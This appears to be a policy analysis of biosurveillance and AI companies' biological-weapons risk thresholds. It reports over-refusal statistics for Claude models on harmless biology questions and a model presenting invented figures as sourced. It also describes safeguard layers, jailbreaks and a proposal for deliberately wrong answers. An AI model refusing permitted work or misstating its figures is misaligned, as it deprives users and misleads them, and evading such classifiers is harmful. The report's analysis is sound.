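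Suppose, again only for illustration, that a network of 100 sites tests one sample per site each week, or 5,200 a year, and that errors produce at least 10 suspicious reads in one of every 1,000 samples and at least 100 in one of every 100,000. An alarm threshold of 10 reads would cause about five false alarms a year, while a threshold of 100 would cause about one every 19 years. If each false alarm costs $1 million in staff time and repeat tests, the lower threshold would add about $5 million a year.

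If a new pandemic virus arrives once in 50 years, the network will spend about $260 million on extra false alarms for each real one. The lower threshold is then worthwhile if 17 more days of warning are worth at least $260 million, which is less than a dollar per American. By comparison, RAND estimated that CDC's existing wastewater system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a COVID-scale pandemic, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. That estimate covers a different technology and a full year of use, but the gap is wide enough that the direct cost of false alarms should rarely determine which threshold to choose.

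Lost trust is a more serious problem. A health officer who has dealt with five false alarms in a year may wait for another week's sample before acting on the sixth. Waiting for two more weekly samples would use up most of the 17 days.

Officials could reduce this problem by using a separate threshold for each action. After ten reads, the laboratory might repeat the test, sequence the sample more deeply and check stored samples from other cities, without any public announcement. Once the laboratory knew enough of the sequence, it could design a PCR test, which is cheaper and more sensitive than sequencing. Officials could warn the public only about findings that passed these checks.

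### Sampling aircraft and travellers

A virus that emerges abroad may reach an airport before it spreads through a city. CDC's Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme, which began in 2021, collects nasal swabs from arriving passengers who volunteer and tests aircraft wastewater. Its partners include the companies Ginkgo Biosecurity and XWell. RTTNews' *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026) reports that the programme published its first two sequences of a new influenza variant, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before anyone else published one.

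SecureBio worked with Ginkgo and CDC to test whether metagenomic sequencing works better on aircraft waste than on municipal sewage. In late 2023 they took samples at Boston's Logan airport from a triturator, a machine that processes waste from many aircraft before it enters the sewer, and compared them with samples from the treatment plant that serves greater Boston. McLaren reports that human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant in the aircraft waste, ranging from 5.5 to 120 times across ten groups of viruses. This is probably because the waste had not travelled through miles of pipes lined with bacteria.

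McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, a laboratory would need about $1,000 of sequencing to find the virus in a sample of city sewage, but only about $75 to find it in a sample from aircraft.

The comparison covers four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people than a city's sewage, so it is more likely to contain nothing from people with a rare infection, in which case more sequencing will not detect it. Aircraft sampling seems best suited to finding a virus that is already common among travellers from an affected region. City sewage is still needed to detect an outbreak that begins at home.

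Airports can also sample the air in their terminals. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports that PCR found the COVID-19 virus in 98.3% of air samples and influenza A in 17.2%. The influenza results correlated closely with national clinical data (0.86) but less closely with results from aircraft wastewater (0.48). For COVID-19, results from the different kinds of sample did not correlate significantly. A test that is positive 98% of the time is of little use for judging whether infections are rising. The study used methods that target known pathogens, so it does not show whether air sampling could find a new one.

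Airport results are useful only if they reach someone who can respond. Adalja and colleagues found that, in at least some cases, nearby cities do not routinely receive them. Grimm writes in a policy brief that CDC's traveller programme omits details such as the flight or airport of origin from its published data, partly because officials fear that linking a pathogen to a country will encourage discrimination. Grimm wants to make publishing these details mandatory. Without them, outside scientists have a harder time tracing where a virus came from.

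### Biothreat Radar

The Trump administration proposes to use metagenomic sequencing at airports and elsewhere in the country, under the name Biothreat Radar. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, its budget request for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, asks for an extra $45 million. Of this, $22 million would expand the traveller programme and add metagenomic sequencing to it. The other $23 million would go to Advanced Molecular Detection, CDC's programme for sequencing pathogens, to build up domestic metagenomic surveillance. CDC also plans to use AI to analyse the results.

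The administration has sometimes described the system as if it were already working. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it could detect dangerous pathogens early enough to prevent catastrophe. But sources inside and outside CDC told the news site NOTUS that the system did not appear to exist yet (*RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn't Appear to Exist Yet*).

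The plan is to deliver results within 24 hours, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026). Metagenomic sequencing typically takes at least several days, Adalja and colleagues write. If infections double every five days, they grow 2.6-fold in a week but only 15% in a day. At that rate, cutting the turnaround from seven days to one would save six days, but setting the alarm threshold ten times too high would delay the alarm by about 17 days.

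The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's summary, the bill supports full funding for Biothreat Radar. The vote followed party lines, which the Clinical Research Forum thought made passage by the full House uncertain. By 24 June the House had passed only two of its spending bills, and this was not one of them (Kuo, *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, 2026). The Senate committee still had to write its own version, after which the two chambers would negotiate.

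*House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the same bill would cut CDC's budget by $1 billion. Adalja and colleagues calculate that CDC spent about $360 million a year between 2020 and 2025 on genomic surveillance of all kinds, including PCR testing of sewage. CDC received $155 million for this work for 2026, and they put the 2027 request at $70 million. That figure must leave something out, because the requests for Advanced Molecular Detection and the traveller expansion alone come to $88 million. Still, the administration clearly wants more money for metagenomic sequencing and much less for the network that collects most of the sewage.

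Scientific societies and companies also want more money for sequencing. In a joint letter published by ASM, they asked Congress for $175 million for Advanced Molecular Detection, while the administration requested $66 million. Opposition also comes from the right. *CDC's Biothreat Radar*, an article in The New American, warns that testing at airports could make constant health checks normal and lead to vaccine passports. The current programme is voluntary and anonymous, so the objection is to what the government might do later.

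### Who raises the alarm, and who has to act

In 2025 a contractor that sequenced US city sewage found parts of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein alongside genetic material that looked synthetic. The contractor told public health leaders that it could not rule out something malicious. Its report, which arrived just before a holiday weekend, was full of technical language and unlabelled diagrams and did not explain how or why the sample was collected. Experts took several days to establish that the material was a laboratory contaminant introduced during sequencing.

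The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security uses this case to argue that officials lack a way to decide whether to worry and what to do. Few public health workers are trained in metagenomics, and the technical reports they receive often omit the type of sample, the limits of the test, the overall level of concern and a suitable response. The centre's proposed remedy, MetaBridge, would sort findings into levels of concern, attach actions to each level, and specify who must be told, who may act and how quickly. It would also give officials plain-language templates for informing the public, including when an alarm proves false.

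A higher read threshold might not have prevented the 2025 episode, because contamination can produce many reads. Context would have been more useful. The centre gives the example of anthrax in sewage from Uvalde, Texas, where detection is unsurprising because the bacterium occurs there naturally. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error, so staff should repeat the test first. Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami would justify an investigation, and signs of engineering in an H5N1 genome would need urgent expert review. A single threshold would cause false alarms in some of these cases and delay the response in others.

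In 2024, sudden detections of H5 avian influenza in sewage led to costly investigations, which eventually traced the signals to milk processing and the washing of farm vehicles.

Anyone with access to the data, whether a contractor, a university laboratory or a federal agency, can informally raise an alarm. The US health secretary can formally declare a public health emergency, and governors have similar powers in their states, but there is no standard rule for when a sequencing result should lead to either decision. State and local health departments would do most of the practical work, but Adalja and colleagues found that some surveillance programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak.

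Other federal agencies add to the confusion. The Defense Department and CDC run largely parallel systems. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, is planning "large investments" of its own, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), and is testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway. ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department also offered nearly $1 million in prizes for software that can find threats in metagenomic data. Better software could reduce false alarms, but two agencies using different software could reach different conclusions about the same virus.

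In a policy brief, Grimm argues for more openness, proposing that CDC remove human sequences to protect privacy and then publish the data within a day so that outside scientists can also look for threats. Grimm argues that a false positive does much less harm than a missed threat if someone resolves it quickly. In 2025, however, specialists needed several days to resolve one unclear report that had gone only to officials. If outside groups could publish their own warnings, health departments would need a faster way to check them for rapid publication to do more good than harm.

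### Whether to pay for readiness now

Supporters can point to the low price of sequencing. Adalja and colleagues cite a programme in Houston that can test sewage with metagenomic sequencing for as little as $500 a sample. At two samples a week, that comes to $52,000 a year for each sewer system, or $52 million for a thousand systems, which is close to the sum the administration wants for Biothreat Radar.

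Running $500 tests at a thousand sites would provide broad coverage but might still find a virus late. The lowest estimates in the Lancet Microbe study were about $52,000 a year to detect norovirus once 1% of people had caught it and $144,000 to detect a COVID-like virus. Sequencing has become cheaper and laboratories have improved their methods, so these figures may be out of date. But even by McLaren's more recent estimate, a $500 test would not include enough sequencing to find COVID-19 in city sewage when one person in 1,000 had it, unless the laboratory first enriched the sample for known viruses.

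A better argument for starting now is that officials have to learn what normal sewage looks like in each city and rehearse their response, and neither is easy during an emergency. The Johns Hopkins centre cites PulseNet, a US network that tracks foodborne disease. When it adopted whole-genome sequencing, it introduced common methods, shared data systems and staff training along with the machines. The centre credits this approach with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year. The outbreaks PulseNet tracks involve known bacteria that cause illness every year, so there would be far fewer chances to show that a system for rare new viruses works.

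Grimm's policy brief proposes that CDC start by sequencing 10 to 20% of the samples it already collects, from five to ten large metropolitan areas and at least three international airports. The brief predicts that metagenomic sequencing will compete on cost with targeted tests in three to ten years. A small pilot would build experience without committing CDC to today's prices across the country, though the forecast could also be used to argue for waiting.

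Vaccines, drugs and other medical defences also need money. PHEMCE (2026), the US government group that coordinates them, estimates that it needs $66.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 and expects to fall $33.5 billion short. An early warning is less useful if there is no treatment to distribute. But cancelling Biothreat Radar would barely reduce the shortfall, because its $45 million is under 1% of the gap for a single year.

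The existing wastewater network has a stronger claim to funding than Biothreat Radar. Local health departments can use its measles results now, whereas they may never receive a warning about an unknown virus. The network's sites and staff would also supply many of the samples for metagenomic sequencing. If Congress pays for Biothreat Radar but lets the network shrink, CDC could have better sequencing but fewer sites to collect samples from. Adalja and colleagues recommend that the government first review five years of its own data to see which outbreaks each method detected and in which kind of sample.

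## Thresholds written by AI companies for biological weapons risk

Safeguards on AI models are meant to work before an outbreak begins. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to state which severe risks they would find intolerable, and twelve companies have since published safety frameworks. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include capability thresholds for biological weapons, but the three companies disagree about whose abilities matter, what to compare a model with and how much harm to count.

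### What each threshold covers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' wording in July 2026. It used OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Its Anthropic wording was already out of date, because the company had rewritten its upper threshold in May. The newer text appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

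Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind uses the broader label CBRN, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model can do | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain known types of weapon and use them | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
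| OpenAI High | Novices | Give meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Provide uplift in reference scenarios | None stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, in developing a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
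| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enable the expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis alone | None stated | "Highly dangerous" |

The first three rows describe roughly the same danger, that people without expert skills could produce a known agent. Anterola and colleagues think the companies could in principle agree on a common standard for this danger, but warn that the thresholds are similar only in wording. Agreement on the upper level is further off. Google DeepMind has no published equivalent, and OpenAI has not shown in any published evaluation how it would recognise a Critical model.

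Google DeepMind's threshold also differs from the others because it depends on expected harm as well as ability. Suppose a model could guide a novice through most of the work, but only 50 vetted scientists could use it. The model might meet OpenAI's definition of High while adding too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

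The baseline matters because models improve in steps. If each of five successive models raises a team's chance of success by a fifth over the one before, the team's chance ends up about two and a half times what it was at the start. A company that compares every model only with its predecessor may never see a significant increase. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem where they name a fixed year as the baseline.

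When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters on users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, the company promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and says it will advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. OpenAI's cyber work shows how it responds to a High classification. When it classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks in April 2026, it added safeguards, opened a programme for trusted users and published its test results.

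### Why Anthropic rewrote CB-2

The change to CB-2 came after Anthropic acknowledged, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even CB-1. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold was a bigger problem. At the time, it applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded that, if this wording was read literally, Opus 4.7 and many existing models already gave such help. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold, arguing that a literal reading missed the risk the policy was meant to address. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

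The revision took effect on 26 May. It raised the capability a model must have to reach the threshold, from helping significantly to replacing a scarce specialist, but lowered the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that the new text is meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

Two weeks later the company released a model that it believed could, without safeguards, significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but it judged that the model fell below CB-2. That judgment would have been much harder to defend under the April wording. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had announced the problem in April, and a threshold that many existing models arguably cross is no use for deciding when to add protection. The simplest way to address the suspicion would be to judge each new model under both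 the old and the new wording for a while after every revision.

### Declarations made as a precaution

Since 2025 the companies have mostly avoided saying that a model has definitely reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1. That year OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold but treated it as High anyway, and it did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It said its biological tests of GPT-5.5 ruled out Critical.

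Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its main threshold. The model had reached an earlier warning level, the "alert threshold", and the company added precautionary safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also added safeguards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it placed below the main threshold. Anthropic still applies its CB-1 protections to its strongest models. It thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

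This caution is sensible because proving that a model can help a novice make a weapon would take long and expensive trials. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out that ability doesn't have to wait for them. But outsiders then learn very little from a declaration, because they can't tell whether the model worries its developer or the developer has been unable to measure the model's abilities.

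### How Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5

The most detailed recent example of such a decision is Anthropic's release of one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and is available only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights and extra safeguards, and anyone can use it. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes how the company reached its judgement.

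Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. For many of the biological tests, it used an earlier version of the model without the usual training to avoid harm, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consulting firm Deloitte assembled a panel of specialists to probe the model, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of whether the model could relate a biological sequence to its function. External experts graded some of the results. The trials with human participants were small; one compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

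The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might meet CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with six experts in using language models and asked each pair to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist pairs had produced better plans than any specialist pair. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

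This result is striking for a threshold about replacing specialists, but it comes from a very small sample of three pairs on each side. The time saved is an estimate made without a comparison group, and the participants produced plans that nobody had to carry out in a laboratory.

Other findings suggested that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic concluded that it was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most kinds of world-class expert. In the chemical tests, it made arithmetic errors and proposed over-optimistic plans that it later had to withdraw. It also presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate the figures to tell which were real.

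Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team and materially improve its chances, but could not supply expertise the team lacked. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

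At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence about a new model and colleagues criticise it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, then makes the final determination. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive approve this report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

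Although Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, it added much of the protection it had planned for that level. It gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biological research, and began a programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. The largest remaining weakness was security. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights, but it did not believe that any state was making this a priority. For models at CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that would probably prevent such theft, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

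Outsiders see the system card and an edited version of each risk report. At least 200 employees see the full version. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses a separate threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without a mandatory outside review, although the trust can ask for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

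### How the safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has catalogued the safeguards available against biological misuse. Some limit a model's hazardous knowledge, either by filtering material out of the training data or by trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. But the same knowledge of pathogens supports vaccine research, and models can often regain what they have unlearned.

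Refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for answers that human or automated reviewers prefer. Because the knowledge remains, some users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer anyway.

Most large developers add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. In October 2024, Anthropic described a planned design in which one classifier examines the user's request and another rescores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete. These checks have to be quick because the user is waiting, so slower monitoring happens afterwards. A model that uses little compute might scan many conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, with human reviewers for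 difficult cases. Monitoring over time can also reveal a worrying pattern in messages that look harmless individually.

If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all three together would miss one in a thousand. In practice, a request that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the others, so the three together would miss more than that.

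Managed access relaxes the filters for people who have a good reason to ask. Anthropic planned to assess both the applicant's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. Such checks raise privacy concerns, and an impostor may pass them with a stolen identity.

The forum also lists some experimental ideas, including having models deliberately give subtly wrong answers to people suspected of misuse, though it acknowledges that this could mislead legitimate researchers. This idea seems worse than the refusals it would replace, because a scientist can look elsewhere after a refusal but may waste months or have an accident following a false protocol.

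### What the safeguards cost biologists

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, measured both kinds of error. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, of which 398 covered topics that a model should not discuss with the general public and 144 were harmless. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times and recorded whether the model supplied the substance of the requested information.

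Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions, more than any other model, but it also refused almost 24% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless questions, and several other Claude models refused between 11% and 14%. Most of the 52 models refused less than 2% of the harmless questions, but many of those models also answered most of the risky ones.

These figures probably overstate how often a typical biology student would meet a refusal, because 10 of the 24 harmless themes were deliberately close to dangerous ones, and the two strictest models' wrongful refusals were concentrated in those themes. The figures may be too low for a virologist, because the risky set includes 149 questions about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask. The benchmark counts refusals of these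 questions as correct, so the error rate leaves out the answers that a virologist without special access would lose.

Fable 5's filters are stricter still. In the launch post, Anthropic admitted that they sometimes catch harmless requests and that it had chosen to be cautious. SOCRadar, a cybersecurity company, reports Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions triggered no filter. That figure covers all subjects and all users, so it is weak evidence of how often biologists trigger the filters. If biologists accounted for one session in 100, every one of their sessions could trigger a filter and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

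Anthropic softened the effect in its apps by sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and telling the user. A biologist with a harmless question may get a slightly worse answer instead of none. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal unless they set up the same fallback.

Safeguards can become stricter without blocking much more harmless work. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. It still refused far fewer risky questions than the strictest Claude models, and closing the remaining gap may block more harmless work.

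Over the same weeks, the share of risky questions that GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and the share that xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as High in April, but that label would not have revealed the substantial drop in the model's refusals.

### Knowledge, speed and conflicts of interest

Companies have two advantages in setting thresholds. They can study a model before anyone else has it, including versions without safeguards, and they can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It described the flaw in CB-2 in April and replaced the wording in May, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

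AI companies also profit from releasing the models they judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

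Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most also scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, though Anthropic scored 75%. The scores cover written promises, so a company might behave better or worse than its score. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

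Anthropic responds to the conflict of interest with internal checks. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company says it will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. When it commissions an outside review, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but the officer and the chief executive still make the decision.

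Vague wording makes this worse. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for the company to specify the right tests in advance, so a developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe. It accepts that companies may disagree greatly about what counts as a strong argument.

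The reply is persuasive about tests but not about harm, because a company can say what probability of a mass-casualty attack it would accept without knowing what next year's tests will look like. If it stated a figure now, outsiders could tell if it later accepted a higher one.

### Competition and the promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's promise was much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original 2023 policy included a commitment to pause if adequate measures were not ready in time.

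The February 2026 version replaced this with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. But these promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its own leaders.

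Other developers reason similarly. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when assessing its own contribution to risk. The argument against pausing alone has some force, since a pause by one company would not remove its competitors' models, but it is open to Koessler and colleagues' objection that every company can use it. Anthropic at least exposes this reasoning to criticism by requiring itself to analyse its competitors publicly and to obtain the board's and the trust's approval when the comparison is important.

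### Models beyond the thresholds

A threshold binds only the company that adopts it. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. Anthropic has a detailed framework, but it has had no formal threshold for cyberattacks since February 2026, so its policy does not require the company's restrictions on Mythos 5's cyber abilities.

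For biology, open-weight models are a larger gap. Every open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' study refused fewer than half of the risky questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% and alone answered 379 of the 398 questions. Consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone Claude refuses can get some kind of answer elsewhere without any technical skill.

The study did not check whether those answers were accurate or usable, and open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Anthropic's new filters target advanced research abilities that weaker models may lack. Company safeguards can therefore still delay a capable attacker, but only while the strongest models remain closed. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos 5, Anthropic's filters will no longer control access to those abilities.

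Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for every developer, with a shared way of measuring it, while allowing each company to be stricter. They found too little evidence to set the minimum for biological weapons. No authority could yet enforce a common minimum, since even California's law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. Anthropic says outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must justify the safety of their models, and whether the justification is good enough.

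## What evidence can support a threshold: a laboratory trial and a harm model

A common minimum for biological weapons would need evidence of how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers measure something close to it and disagree about how much the difference matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest public attempt, a randomised trial in a physical laboratory.

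### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI models.

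The participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. Three of the tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small (P = 0.759).

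The team had registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The team lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but before it learned which participants had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is less troubling because the team could not choose its main measure after seeing the results.

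Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this count overstates the evidence because someone who drops out at an early step also counts as missing from every later one.

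Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

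### What the null result leaves open

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the trial is too small. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

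The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups on the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by 2.62 gives about 17%. Even at that rate, most novices using mid-2025 models would not have completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

The result also gives later researchers a baseline. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that experts had disagreed strongly about what novices could do unaided. If a future trial finds that AI raises success by, say, 15 percentage points, the baseline will make it easier to judge what that gain means.

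The trial does not show whether anyone could carry out a real attack. The work was easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because they had only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

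The trial also does not cover experts, the subject of Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

After the trial, some commentators argued that the novices had failed for lack of tacit skill, while others blamed the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The paper describes findings from the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, a decision that needs no manual skill.

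In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Their notebooks showed that 27 others used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The original study counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested other pieces of DNA. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, that count made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

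The estimate depends considerably on how many people had a workable plan. If 56 did, 21% of them succeeded in the laboratory, compared with 41% if only 29 did. The higher figure probably overstates what the others would have achieved with correct advice, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models made mistakes in the part of the work where a text-based system should be most useful.

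Novices' poor manual skills were not the only problem, so a better chatbot could help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the older models, and cope better with poorly written questions. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find larger effects. That is plausible, but a trial is still needed to show whether novices would recognise and follow the better advice.

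Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that society relies too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard. Yet only five of the 76 completed all three core tasks, so inexperience, poor planning or both still stopped nearly everyone.

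### Why high test scores did not become laboratory success

Models do far better on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists. Novices using AI scored 28%.

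The novices beat the average expert but scored only about half as high as the latest models. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. Much of it is probably because people ask the wrong questions or reject correct answers.

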